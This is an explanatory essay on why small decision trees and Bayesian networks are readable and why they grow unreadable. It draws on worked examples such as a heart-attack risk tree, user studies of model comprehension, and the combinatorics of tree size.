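# Why shallow decision trees and Bayesian networks are readable, and why they stop being readable as features are added

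## What are decision trees and Bayesian networks, and what makes a model readable?

A model here is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that takes in facts about a new case and gives an answer or a probability. Each measured fact is called a feature, such as a patient's age, an applicant's income, or the brightness of a pixel. A decision tree is a model that reaches its answer through a series of questions, each about one feature. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

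Research on rules and trees learned from data began in the middle of the twentieth century, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020). *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011) traces the networks to the late 1970s, when researchers wanted to model how a reader combines expectations about meaning with the evidence on the page.

Decision trees and Bayesian networks have a reputation for being readable, meaning that a person can look over the entire model and work out what answer it will give. This reputation is based on small examples, such as a tree with three questions, which anyone can follow. Almost nobody could take in a tree with three thousand questions.

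### A tree with three questions

In the late 1970s researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center followed 215 patients after a heart attack. They recorded 19 variables for each patient and noted who was still alive after 30 days. From these records the statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues built a test of three questions to pick out the patients in danger. According to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, it was more accurate than any other known test. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, draw the tree, which runs as follows:

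1. Was the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours above 91? If not, the patient is at high risk and the questions stop.
2. If it was, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the risk is low.
3. If so, does the patient have sinus tachycardia (a fast but regular heartbeat)? If yes, the risk is high; if no, it is low.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman's blood pressure never fell below 110 and her heart rate is normal. Her pressure is above 91, so the next question is about her age. She is older than 62.5, so the next question is whether she has tachycardia. She doesn't, so the tree classifies her as low risk. The tree classifies a man whose blood pressure dropped to 85 as high risk after the first question, whatever his age.

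The end points that hold the answers are called leaves, and this tree has four. A path is the chain of questions from the top of the tree to a leaf. The woman's path has three questions and the man's has one. The depth of a tree is the number of questions on its longest path, which is three here.

An algorithm chose the questions and the cut-off values. It starts with all the cases in one group, tries every feature at every possible cut-off, and keeps the question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. Then it does the same inside each group. One common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

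$$1-\sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the group that belongs to class $j$. It is zero when every case in the group belongs to the same class.

The American Mathematical Society column works through an example with 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, and four measurements per flower. The initial impurity is $1 - 3 \times (1/3)^2 = 2/3$. The first question, whether the petal is at most 2.45 cm long, puts all 50 flowers of one species in one group, with impurity zero. The other 100 flowers are split evenly between the other two species, so their impurity is 1/2. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1/3$, half the initial value. With a second question, about petal width, the tree classifies 96% of the flowers correctly.

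The algorithm could go on until every leaf held a single species. That larger tree would make no mistakes on these 150 flowers, but it would do so partly by memorising their quirks, and it would be a worse guide to new flowers. Statisticians call this overfitting. Breiman and his colleagues therefore grew the large tree first and then cut it back, looking for the version with the lowest value of

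$$R(T) + \alpha \times (\text{number of leaves}),$$

where $R(T)$ is the cost of the tree's errors and $\alpha$ is a charge for each leaf. In the column's account the charge is there to protect accuracy on new cases. A shorter tree for the human reader comes as a by-product.

### A network with five variables

The classic small Bayesian network, which Pearl uses in several of his writings, describes what makes a pavement slippery. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Each of these effects is drawn as an arrow from one variable, called the parent, to another, so "wet" has two parents, rain and sprinkler, and "slippery" has one.

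The missing arrows carry information too. Pearl explains that no arrow runs from season to slippery because the season influences slipperiness only through conditions such as wetness. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, add that someone who lives where pavements freeze might want to draw that arrow. Pearl's book chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* uses the same idea to define parents formally. Given some ordering of the variables, a variable's parents are a smallest set of earlier variables that, once known, make the other earlier ones uninformative about it. Since arrows run only from earlier to later variables, the graph cannot contain a cycle.

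Each variable then needs a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_i P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i).$$

For the pavement this becomes

$$P(\text{season})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{wet}\mid\text{rain, sprinkler})\,P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet}).$$

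Suppose every variable has two values, so the season is either dry or rainy. Each variable then needs one probability for each combination of its parents' values, because the probabilities of its two values add up to one.

| Variable | Parents | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Season | none | 1 |
| Rain | season | 2 |
| Sprinkler | season | 2 |
| Wet | rain, sprinkler | 4 |
| Slippery | wet | 2 |
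| **Total** | | **11** |

Without the graph, we would need a probability for each of the $2^5 = 32$ combinations of the five variables. These must add up to one, so 31 numbers are enough to work out the last. (Pearl's version has four seasons, which raises the counts to 17 with the graph and 63 without it.) The difference grows quickly as variables are added. For 30 two-valued variables with five parents each, Fisher (2019) gives a maximum of 960 numbers for the network, compared with more than a billion for the full joint distribution. The network needs far fewer numbers only while each variable has few parents.

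*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* supplies numbers for a version with a cloudy sky in place of the season.

In this 2025 paper's example, the sky is cloudy half the time. It rains with probability 0.6 under cloud and never under a clear sky, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.1 under cloud and 0.7 under a clear sky. The probability that all five variables (cloud, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) are true is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.0216$, or about 2%.

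The same tables let us update the probability of rain after seeing the sprinkler running. Before this observation, the probability of rain was $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$. The sprinkler runs under cloud with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ and under a clear sky with probability $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$, for a total of 0.40. Rain and sprinkler occur together with probability $0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$, so the probability of rain given the sprinkler is $0.03 / 0.40 = 0.075$. The probability falls even though no arrow joins the two variables, because a running sprinkler makes a clear sky more likely and it never rains under a clear sky.

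The drawing of a decision tree is also the procedure for using it. Pearl and Russell describe Bayesian networks, by contrast, as "direct representations of the world, not of reasoning processes", and a reader who understands every arrow still has to do the arithmetic. Their formula for the probability that the sprinkler is on, given that the pavement is slippery, divides one sum of products by another. With two values per variable, that means dividing a sum of eight products by a sum of sixteen, with five factors in each product, for a network of only five variables.

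### Interpretable by design

People call a model interpretable by design, or inherently interpretable, when its structure is meant to serve as the explanation. The alternative is to train whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. One post-hoc method trains a simple surrogate model to copy the complicated model's answers, sometimes only for cases similar to the one being explained. Another, the saliency map, highlights the pixels in an image that would most change the output if altered.

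A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can describe the model incorrectly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that changing one pixel can produce a very different saliency map. He also worries about explanations that developers tune until people find them satisfying, and compares them to admissions decisions that officials credit to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender. The heart-attack tree has no separate explanation that could be wrong, because the doctor reads the model itself.

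Lipton still sees value in post-hoc methods, which let people learn something about an opaque model without giving up its accuracy. Human beings are interpretable only through this kind of explanation, since people may decide by one process and explain the decision by another.

### What Lipton means by transparency

Lipton complains that papers call their models interpretable without defining the word. For models that people are meant to understand by their inner workings, he distinguishes between understanding the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that trained it.

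A model as a whole has simulatability if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. "Readable" is a plain word for the same property. Lipton notes that for trees it can mean two things, being able to follow one path or being able to read the whole tree, because the tree's total size may grow much faster than the length of a path. A tree in which every path has ten questions contains 1,023 questions, but a prediction for one patient uses only ten. A nurse could get that prediction in a minute or two, while an auditor checking whether the tree ever rates a patient over 80 as low risk might have to search hundreds of branches.

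In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a point in a tree that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". An entry in a Bayesian network's tables can also have an intuitive meaning, such as the probability that the pavement is wet when it is raining and the sprinkler is off. A model can still be decomposable when it is too big to simulate, so Molnar and colleagues treat analysing its components as possible without understanding the entire model.

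Reading a model part by part requires inputs that mean something on their own, which excludes anonymous or heavily engineered features. People also dispute whether a named feature means what its name suggests. Even with meaningful inputs, the meaning of a part can depend on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

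Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. For a linear model, we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks. A person can have this kind of understanding without the others. The splitting procedure for the irises is simple arithmetic, but someone who has mastered it may still be unable to read the 1,023-question tree it produces from a larger dataset.

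Lipton therefore concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". A deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That range is still roughly as wide as ten questions to ten thousand, and only experiments with human readers can narrow it. Molnar and colleagues also say that deep trees, and linear models with hundreds of features and complex interaction terms, stop being very interpretable.

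### Why small trees and linear models are easy to grasp

If no type of model is readable at every size, what makes the small ones readable? The philosopher Tim Räz addresses this question in *ML interpretability* (2024). He considers only the function that a trained model computes from inputs to outputs, not how the model was trained or whether the function is true to the world. On his account, understanding the function means grasping it well enough to say, for example, how the output would change if an input changed.

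A linear model has the form

$$f(X)=\beta+w_1X_1+\dots+w_nX_n.$$

A linear model is additive, meaning it sums a separate contribution from each feature. If a linear loan score adds two points for every year in the same job, it adds them for every applicant, whatever their income. Anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point therefore knows how it behaves everywhere. According to Räz, people understand a linear model through the form of the function.

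Trees work differently. A tree divides all possible cases into regions and gives one answer in each, which in symbols is

$$f(x)=\sum_i c_i\, I(x\in R_i),$$

where $R_i$ is a region, $c_i$ is the answer there, and $I$ equals one if the case falls in the region and zero if it does not. The heart-attack tree has four regions, one per leaf. Knowing that it rates 40-year-olds with good blood pressure as low risk tells a reader nothing about its verdict on 70-year-olds. What makes a small tree graspable, Räz argues, is the form of the partition: a short run of yes-or-no questions describes each region. The reader has to begin with the whole division and then look at the answers, where with a linear model one can begin from a single feature.

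The account also explains why only small trees count as interpretable. A tree of unlimited size can match an arbitrarily complicated function at every point in a finite dataset. Nobody can grasp such a function, even when it is written out as a tree. Räz declines to set a cutoff for "small" and treats interpretability as a matter of degree, which falls as the tree grows.

He names four things that affect how readable a model is: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far a single input's effect departs from a straight line, and how much the inputs interact. These do not combine into one score. In the heart-attack tree, the effect of tachycardia depends on both age and blood pressure. This three-way interaction would be awkward to plot or to put in a formula, but it is easy to follow as three yes-or-no questions.

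Räz and Lipton draw different conclusions from this variety. Lipton suspects that "interpretability" is ill-defined. Räz replies that people understand different types of model by different means, and that these means can be described clearly for each type. For trees the dispute has little practical effect, because both say that readability depends on the tree's size. Bayesian networks fit Räz's scheme less well. Their product formula splits a large distribution into small tables that a reader can take one at a time, but none of the tables contains the answer to a question such as the one about rain and the sprinkler.

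### Available and relevant features

Räz's first two dimensions, the number of inputs and the size of the model, are easy to confuse. He says that interpretability generally declines as inputs are added, but that a small tree stays understandable even when the data contain many features, because a reader can ignore every feature the tree never splits on.

The number of features can mean the number available or the number relevant. The available features are all those in the data, and the San Diego patients had 19. The relevant features are those on which the correct answer depends. The tree uses three features, which were enough for the accuracy it achieved, but more may be relevant. Some of the other 16 may matter too little to survive the pruning, and some may carry much the same information as a feature the algorithm had already picked.

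Suppose the hospital adds 981 laboratory readings that have no bearing on survival, so that 1,000 features are available. The algorithm has more work to do. By the American Mathematical Society column's rule, the number of splits to consider at the top of the tree is the number of cases times the number of features, which rises from 4,085 to 215,000. The doctor can go on using the same three questions. (There is a catch: with so many readings and only 215 patients, some useless reading is likely to line up with survival by chance, and a careless algorithm may build it into the tree.)

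Now suppose instead that one of the 19 features the hospital already measures, say diabetes, turns out to change the correct verdict for some patients at each of the four leaves. Each leaf has to become a question about diabetes with two leaves below it, so the tree grows from four leaves to eight. Another such feature would make it sixteen. A linear score would need one more term for each feature.

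## How large a decision tree can people use?

Lipton's "reasonable time" is too vague to settle whether a doctor could still use the heart-attack tree if it grew from four leaves to sixteen. To get a firmer answer, several groups of researchers since 2011 have given people models to work with and recorded their speed and mistakes. Most of the models were small, and the most detailed study of trees included no tree with more than 11 leaves.

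### Eleven trees about animals

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 people in Slovenia and Croatia 98 questions about 11 trees. The participants included data-mining experts, computing students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, and a few IT specialists with little or no experience of trees. Fifty-two people finished every task. The trees sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammal, bird and insect, using features that require only school biology (whether the animal has a backbone, whether it breathes, how many legs it has). The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7, and some had questions with three or four branches instead of two.

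Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | What people had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find an animal's class from a list of its features | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, and which would have to stay the same, for the animal to land in a different class | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement about a class | 96.0% |
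| Discover | Find the unusual property that sets a few members of a class apart, as with birds that cannot fly | 72.8% |

Almost everyone could use a tree to classify an animal. In the discover task, people had to find a class that appeared at two different leaves and work out what separated the two leaves. Experts got 89% of these answers right and students 64%. The students had some training in data mining, yet they were wrong more than a third of the time on trees that had only 3 to 11 leaves and fitted on one screen. Experts also did better on the explain task (96% against 83%), while the two groups did equally well on the validate task. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys which recruit only students may give biased results.

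Question depth, which earlier researchers had usually overlooked, had the most influence on answer time and difficulty. Piltaver and colleagues define it as the depth of the deepest leaf that a person must consult to answer a question. In the heart-attack tree, classifying the man whose blood pressure fell to 85 has a question depth of one, and classifying the 70-year-old woman has a question depth of three. The researchers compared questions of different depths while keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches fixed. In the classify task, greater depth significantly lengthened the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and raised the rated difficulty in 16 of them, but it made no difference to accuracy. In the three harder tasks, accuracy fell slightly as depth increased, but the drop was not statistically significant.

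Adding leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question was not trivial. If the answer is one step from the top, a reader can ignore everything below the other branches.

When people rated how hard each of the 11 trees was to understand as a whole, the average rating was more closely related to the number of leaves than to the depth of the tree. The correlation was 0.97 for leaves and 0.57 for depth, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. These results are compatible with the importance of question depth, because classifying an animal means following one path, while understanding a whole tree means understanding all of its paths, and every leaf adds one. Depth is a poor guide to the number of paths, since the longest path in a ten-leaf tree of yes-or-no questions can have anywhere from four to nine questions. When respondents compared two trees with nine leaves each,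 one of depth 2 and the other of depth 4, they had almost no preference on average, and the minority who saw more than a slight difference split about evenly.

Piltaver and colleagues also propose measures that combine the size of a tree with the length of its paths. The more successful one adds up, for every leaf $l$, the number of branches $b_i$ at each question on the way there:

$$c=\sum_l w_l\sum_{i\in\text{path}(l)} b_i.$$

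With every weight $w_l$ set to one, the heart-attack tree scores $2+4+6+6=18$, since its leaves lie one, two, three and three questions down and every question has two branches. The weights can instead be the share of cases that end at each leaf. If a quarter of the patients ended at each leaf, the score would be 4.5. If 70% ended at the first leaf and 10% at each of the others, it would be 3.0, because most patients would need only one question. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.90 for the unweighted measure and 0.94 for the weighted one. A plain count of leaves did slightly better than either, but with only 11 trees the difference is weak evidence that it is a better measure.

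Other things besides size affected the ratings. People compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible than the other. More than 90% found a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10, and the average preference was 1.92. The preference for meaningful feature and class names over random ones was nearly as strong, at 1.54. The preference for a diagram over a plain-text listing of the same tree was stronger than both, at 2.31. These ratings are opinions, and nobody timed people as they used a tree with random names. In measured performance, people took longer and made more errors when they checked a negated statement against a tree, and this effect was larger than that of adding leaves or depth.

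On average, people rated all 11 trees as easier than "difficult to comprehend". The study therefore shows how difficulty grows among trees that people can manage, but it included none that they couldn't, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending its results to much larger trees. They add that this limit matters little because people rarely use large trees in practice. If so, the reason may be that people can't read them, and the study doesn't show at what size trees become unreadable.

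### Other formats and other readers

Decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, may be easier to use than trees. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared the two formats with each other and with written rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. The best results came from tables in which each case matches exactly one entry.

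The finding gives some reason to doubt that trees are the natural choice for beginners, but it probably depends on the number of features. A table that lists every combination of yes-or-no conditions doubles in length with each new condition, so ten conditions would need 1,024 entries. A tree can leave out combinations that make no difference to the answer.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested simulatability in Lipton's sense by asking people to run models by hand (*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 2019). They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved an addition problem and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability) and a small neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The data were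 artificial, with two, three or five features labelled by letters, so background knowledge couldn't help.

Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for one set of numbers. The researchers then changed one of the numbers and asked for the new answer. Someone who guessed would have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

| Model | Right on the original case | Right after the change | Right on both |
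|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree did best by a clear margin, and after the change people's answers about the neural network were no better than guesses. Part of the gap arises because using a tree means repeatedly comparing a number with a cut-off, while the other models require multiplication and addition. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a neural network.

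Even for the tree, nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong, compared with fewer than 3% in the animal study's classify task. The animal study's readers were data miners and computing students, whom the researchers motivated with a table comparing their scores with other people's. The other study paid members of the public $3.50 each. The animal trees also used familiar names instead of letters. We can't tell from the two studies how much each of these differences contributed, but specialists' success rates are clearly a poor guide to how well the public will read a tree.

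Slack and colleagues compared different types of model by counting the operations a computer performs to reach an answer. In a tree, each question takes three operations (looking up a value, checking whether this is a leaf, and choosing a branch), and the final leaf takes two more, so a path of five questions takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. They had predicted that people's accuracy would fall as the count rose. It did for trees, but they saw no clear trend for the other models.

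Slack and colleagues also suggest that people may struggle with models that take more than about 100 operations. By the same arithmetic, this would correspond to a path of about 33 questions, but the study doesn't establish that as a limit for trees. The only models of that size it tested were neural networks, so the difficulty could come from the type of model as well as the number of operations. The experiment also covered few features. The researchers had planned to include data with ten, but dropped it after seeing how long people took in a pilot.

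### Which kind of complexity slows readers down?

A tree or a set of rules can grow by gaining more lines, longer lines, or new ideas for the reader to keep track of. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied these separately in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They used rule sets, in which each line gives a condition and its result, and the reader looks for the line that fits the case. The rules described which foods imaginary aliens preferred or which medicines suited them, so that readers could not rely on prior knowledge.

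The researchers recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments, but only 367 of the 900 remained in the analysis, mostly because the researchers excluded anyone who could not get through a set of three practice questions. Some rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Others contained 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. A rule set might name the combination "rainy and grumpy" in one line and use that name in later ones, or write out the combination each time.

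Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each extra concept added about six seconds. The effect of concepts was statistically significant for both food and medicine, but the effect of length was significant for only one of them. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the concepts had names than when the rules spelled them out. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, since they make the lines shorter. They suggest that the names may have made the rules harder to scan.

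This seems compatible with the preference for meaningful names in the animal study, because people already know the word "backbone" but have to look up, work out and remember a newly defined concept in an alien's diet. Lage and colleagues mention earlier research in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes made them faster, so the slowdown may come from the concepts' unfamiliarity as much as from their number.

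None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so anyone facing a harder rule set took longer. Excluding people who failed the practice questions will also have raised the scores. The type of question did affect accuracy. People made more mistakes when they had to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict than when they only had to work out a recommendation.

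The modest difficulty added by extra lines makes sense if readers skip those that don't apply, just as someone following one path through a tree can ignore the other branches. It also suggests that the number of lines or leaves is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Slack and colleagues describe a separate study in which Lage and others used people's responses to guide the training of trees, and found that the best proxy for human judgement, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, varied between datasets.

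### Seeing inside a model and missing its mistakes

People often want a readable model so that they can tell when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on whether readability helps with this. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the aid of a linear model. The model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Some could see the weight on each feature, while others saw only the apartment and the model's prediction. The models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment except one unusual one, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

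People who saw the weights of the two-feature linear model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all the weights of the eight-feature linear model were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. The comparison involving the eight-weight group was not one of the planned tests, but the same pattern appeared in the first two experiments.

Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple, transparent model followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the complex, black-box one. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prediction.

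The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to match the rest of the United States.

The effect disappeared in a third experiment. Participants had written down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, which may have made them look more closely at each one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of numbers was distracting people from the odd combination of rooms, and tested this in a fourth experiment. When participants got no warning, those who saw the weights did worse, as before. When a message pointed out the unusual combination,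 the groups no longer differed significantly.

Distraction is a plausible explanation, and the remedy is easy to apply. The experiment does not count against readable models in general, because the researchers found the flaw by reading the weights. They saw that the model would overvalue bathrooms and designed the test around that error. The harm appeared when people priced a dozen apartments in a row, which is a different use from an auditor taking time to study the model. The participants were members of the public, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results might differ for experts or for decision trees, which they did not test. A tree may be less distracting than eight weights because its reader looks at one question at a time, but this is a guess.

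### How many variables can a person consider at once?

Eight weights may be too many because people can keep only a few things in mind. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a more recent review, puts the capacity of young adults' central memory store at three to five meaningful items. One item can combine several pieces of information. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easy to remember once a reader recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA.

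Remembering items is easier than working out how they affect one another. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested people on the harder task in *How many variables can humans process?* by asking them to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In the heart-attack tree, the effect of a fast heartbeat depends on both age and blood pressure, which is a three-way interaction. If that pattern also differed for patients with diabetes, the interaction would be four-way.

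Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit. The participants were academics used to interpreting this sort of data, according to a summary quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Confidence fell along with performance, according to an announcement by the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The announcement also included a warning that an overloaded worker may simplify the task, leave out something important, and make the wrong decision.

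Halford and colleagues chose problems in which people have to consider all the variables together and have little chance to break the problem into parts, so their result doesn't imply that trees should have at most four levels. A tree splits the problem into questions that people can answer one at a time. Someone who has answered the question about blood pressure can move down a branch and forget about it. This is presumably why people in the animal study could classify just as accurately on long paths as on short ones, with some questions seven levels down.

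The limit is more relevant to a person who wants to understand what the tree has learned. Suppose a doctor asks how the importance of a fast heartbeat varies with age, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. The answer may be spread over a dozen leaves, and the doctor has to combine them into a single five-way pattern. The academics were guessing on problems of this kind. The tree would still give correct answers about individual patients in five quick steps, but grasping a function in Räz's sense seems closer to the harder task of combining the leaves.

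### When people prefer the longer explanation

People do not always want the smallest model. In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand. The animal study has since provided some evidence that they do, at least for small trees. But Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim found in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019) that short explanations are not always convincing.

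The researchers showed people pairs of rules, one shorter and one longer, that made the same sort of prediction and applied to about the same number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Participants said which rule in each pair seemed more plausible. Across a series of experiments with 390 people and nearly 3,000 judgements, the researchers found no preference for shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two of the four topics.

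Fürnkranz and colleagues explain this by separating comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases, from plausibility, which is how likely people are to accept it. For example, people could easily apply a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, but they wouldn't believe it. The researchers also describe learned rules about cities that are equally easy to use. People liked the rule that Summer Olympics host cities have a high quality of life, but disliked one based on how many records and companies the city had produced.

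The experiment did not ask anyone to use the rules, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which participants could not reliably judge whether a rule was true. Participants may therefore have preferred longer rules because extra detail sounds authoritative, which would be a reason for caution about giving people the rules they like. A specialist may have a better reason to want a longer model. A heart-attack tree that used only blood pressure would be the easiest to use, but a cardiologist might reject it because it leaves out the patient's age.

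Alex Freitas, who reviewed comprehensible models, lists several drawbacks of using size as the only measure of comprehensibility. Piltaver and colleagues share this concern and say that oversimplified models can be both inaccurate and hard to understand. There is little evidence about which size people prefer, and researchers disagree about what it shows. In 2011 Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets. Piltaver and colleagues cite the results as evidence that complexity makes a model harder to understand, but Lage and colleagues list the study among those in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable.

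### Is there a safe maximum depth?

Researchers who train trees for human readers often set a maximum depth. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) uses a maximum of six and cites earlier work on compact trees to justify it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares many types of readable model, also limits the depth of its standard trees so that people can simulate them. Neither limit comes from an experiment that found a depth beyond which readers could no longer cope.

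More recent user studies have not filled the gap. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a model that draws each feature's effect as a curve and uses a shallow tree to decide which curve applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. The researchers asked 25 people how the prediction would change with the hour. People answered 54% of the questions correctly with the curves and 34% with heatmaps, the usual way to show how two features interact. The researchers did not balance the order of the two formats across participants, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the difference.

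The same paper varies the depth of the tree to trade readability against accuracy. Across the regression datasets where a more complicated black-box model was more accurate than simple curves, trees of depth one closed a median of 17% of the gap, trees of depth two 37%, and trees of depth three 49%. The median number of interactions a reader had to follow roughly doubled with each level, from 1.9 to 4.5 to 9.6. The user study compared curves with heatmaps but did not compare different depths, so it didn't measure how much understanding people lose at each level.

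Two other studies are less directly relevant. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) reports a link between complexity and people's preferences in an exploratory study of 73 participants, but it used solutions to combinatorial problems, not trees. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people tried to predict the moves of a single tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man, so the study didn't compare trees of different sizes.

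No experiment supports a fixed depth limit, and the animal study gives a reason to doubt that depth is the right thing to limit. Its participants made very few mistakes on paths as long as six questions, so a depth limit of six seems suitable for a nurse who wants an answer about one patient. But a tree of that depth can have up to 64 leaves, almost six times as many as the largest tree in the study, so the limit is untested for an auditor who needs to check the whole tree. It would also rule out a lopsided tree with ten leaves and a longest path of nine questions, even if most patients reached a leaf after one or two questions.

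## Why do trees grow when more features matter?

A tree with six questions on every path has 64 leaves, because each level of questions doubles the number of places where a case can end up. A full tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves. Most trees are smaller because a path can stop as soon as the answer is certain, so a tree's size depends on how early its paths can stop.

A doctor with a checklist can count symptoms without remembering which ones were present, but a decision tree records earlier answers only by the branch a case has followed. Because branches never rejoin after they split, each path must include all the information needed for its answer. When the answer depends on many features together, this can take an enormous number of paths.

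### Counting the signs of a disease

Suppose a doctor should diagnose a disease if at least three of its five signs are present. The rule fits in one sentence, but a decision tree for it has 20 leaves, even with no unnecessary questions. The tree starts with a question about any one of the signs. If that sign is present, the doctor then has to check for at least two of the other four. If it is absent, the doctor has to check for at least three of them. These checks differ, so they need separate branches, and each branch divides again in the same way. A path ends when the doctor has found three signs, or when three are missing, which rules out the diagnosis.

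We can work out the number for any rule of this kind. Let $L(n,k)$ be the number of leaves that a tree needs for the rule "at least $k$ of $n$ signs". After the first question, $n-1$ signs remain, and the patient needs either $k-1$ or $k$ of them, so

$$L(n,k)=L(n-1,k-1)+L(n-1,k).$$

A branch ends in a single leaf when the patient needs no more signs, or needs more signs than are left. Pascal's triangle follows the same pattern: it has ones along its edges, and every other number is the sum of the two above it. The solution is therefore

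$$L(n,k)=\binom{n+1}{k},$$

the number of ways to choose $k$ things out of $n+1$. For three signs out of five, this gives $\binom{6}{3}=20$. The order of the questions makes no difference, because asking about any of the remaining signs leads to the same two smaller tasks. No cleverer arrangement has fewer leaves, although a careless one can have more if its paths include questions that their answers don't need.

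The table compares this rule with two others that use the same signs.

| Diagnose if... | Leaves with 5 signs | Leaves with 9 signs | Leaves with 15 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the signs are present | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| more than half are present | 20 | 252 | 12,870 |
| an odd number are present | 32 | 512 | 32,768 |

If a rule requires all $n$ signs to be present (a conjunction), one missing sign is enough to make the answer no. The tree is therefore a single chain of questions with an exit at each step, and it has $n+1$ leaves. If the rule instead requires an odd number of signs (a parity rule), the last sign can always reverse the answer, so every path must check all $n$ signs and the tree has $2^n$ leaves.

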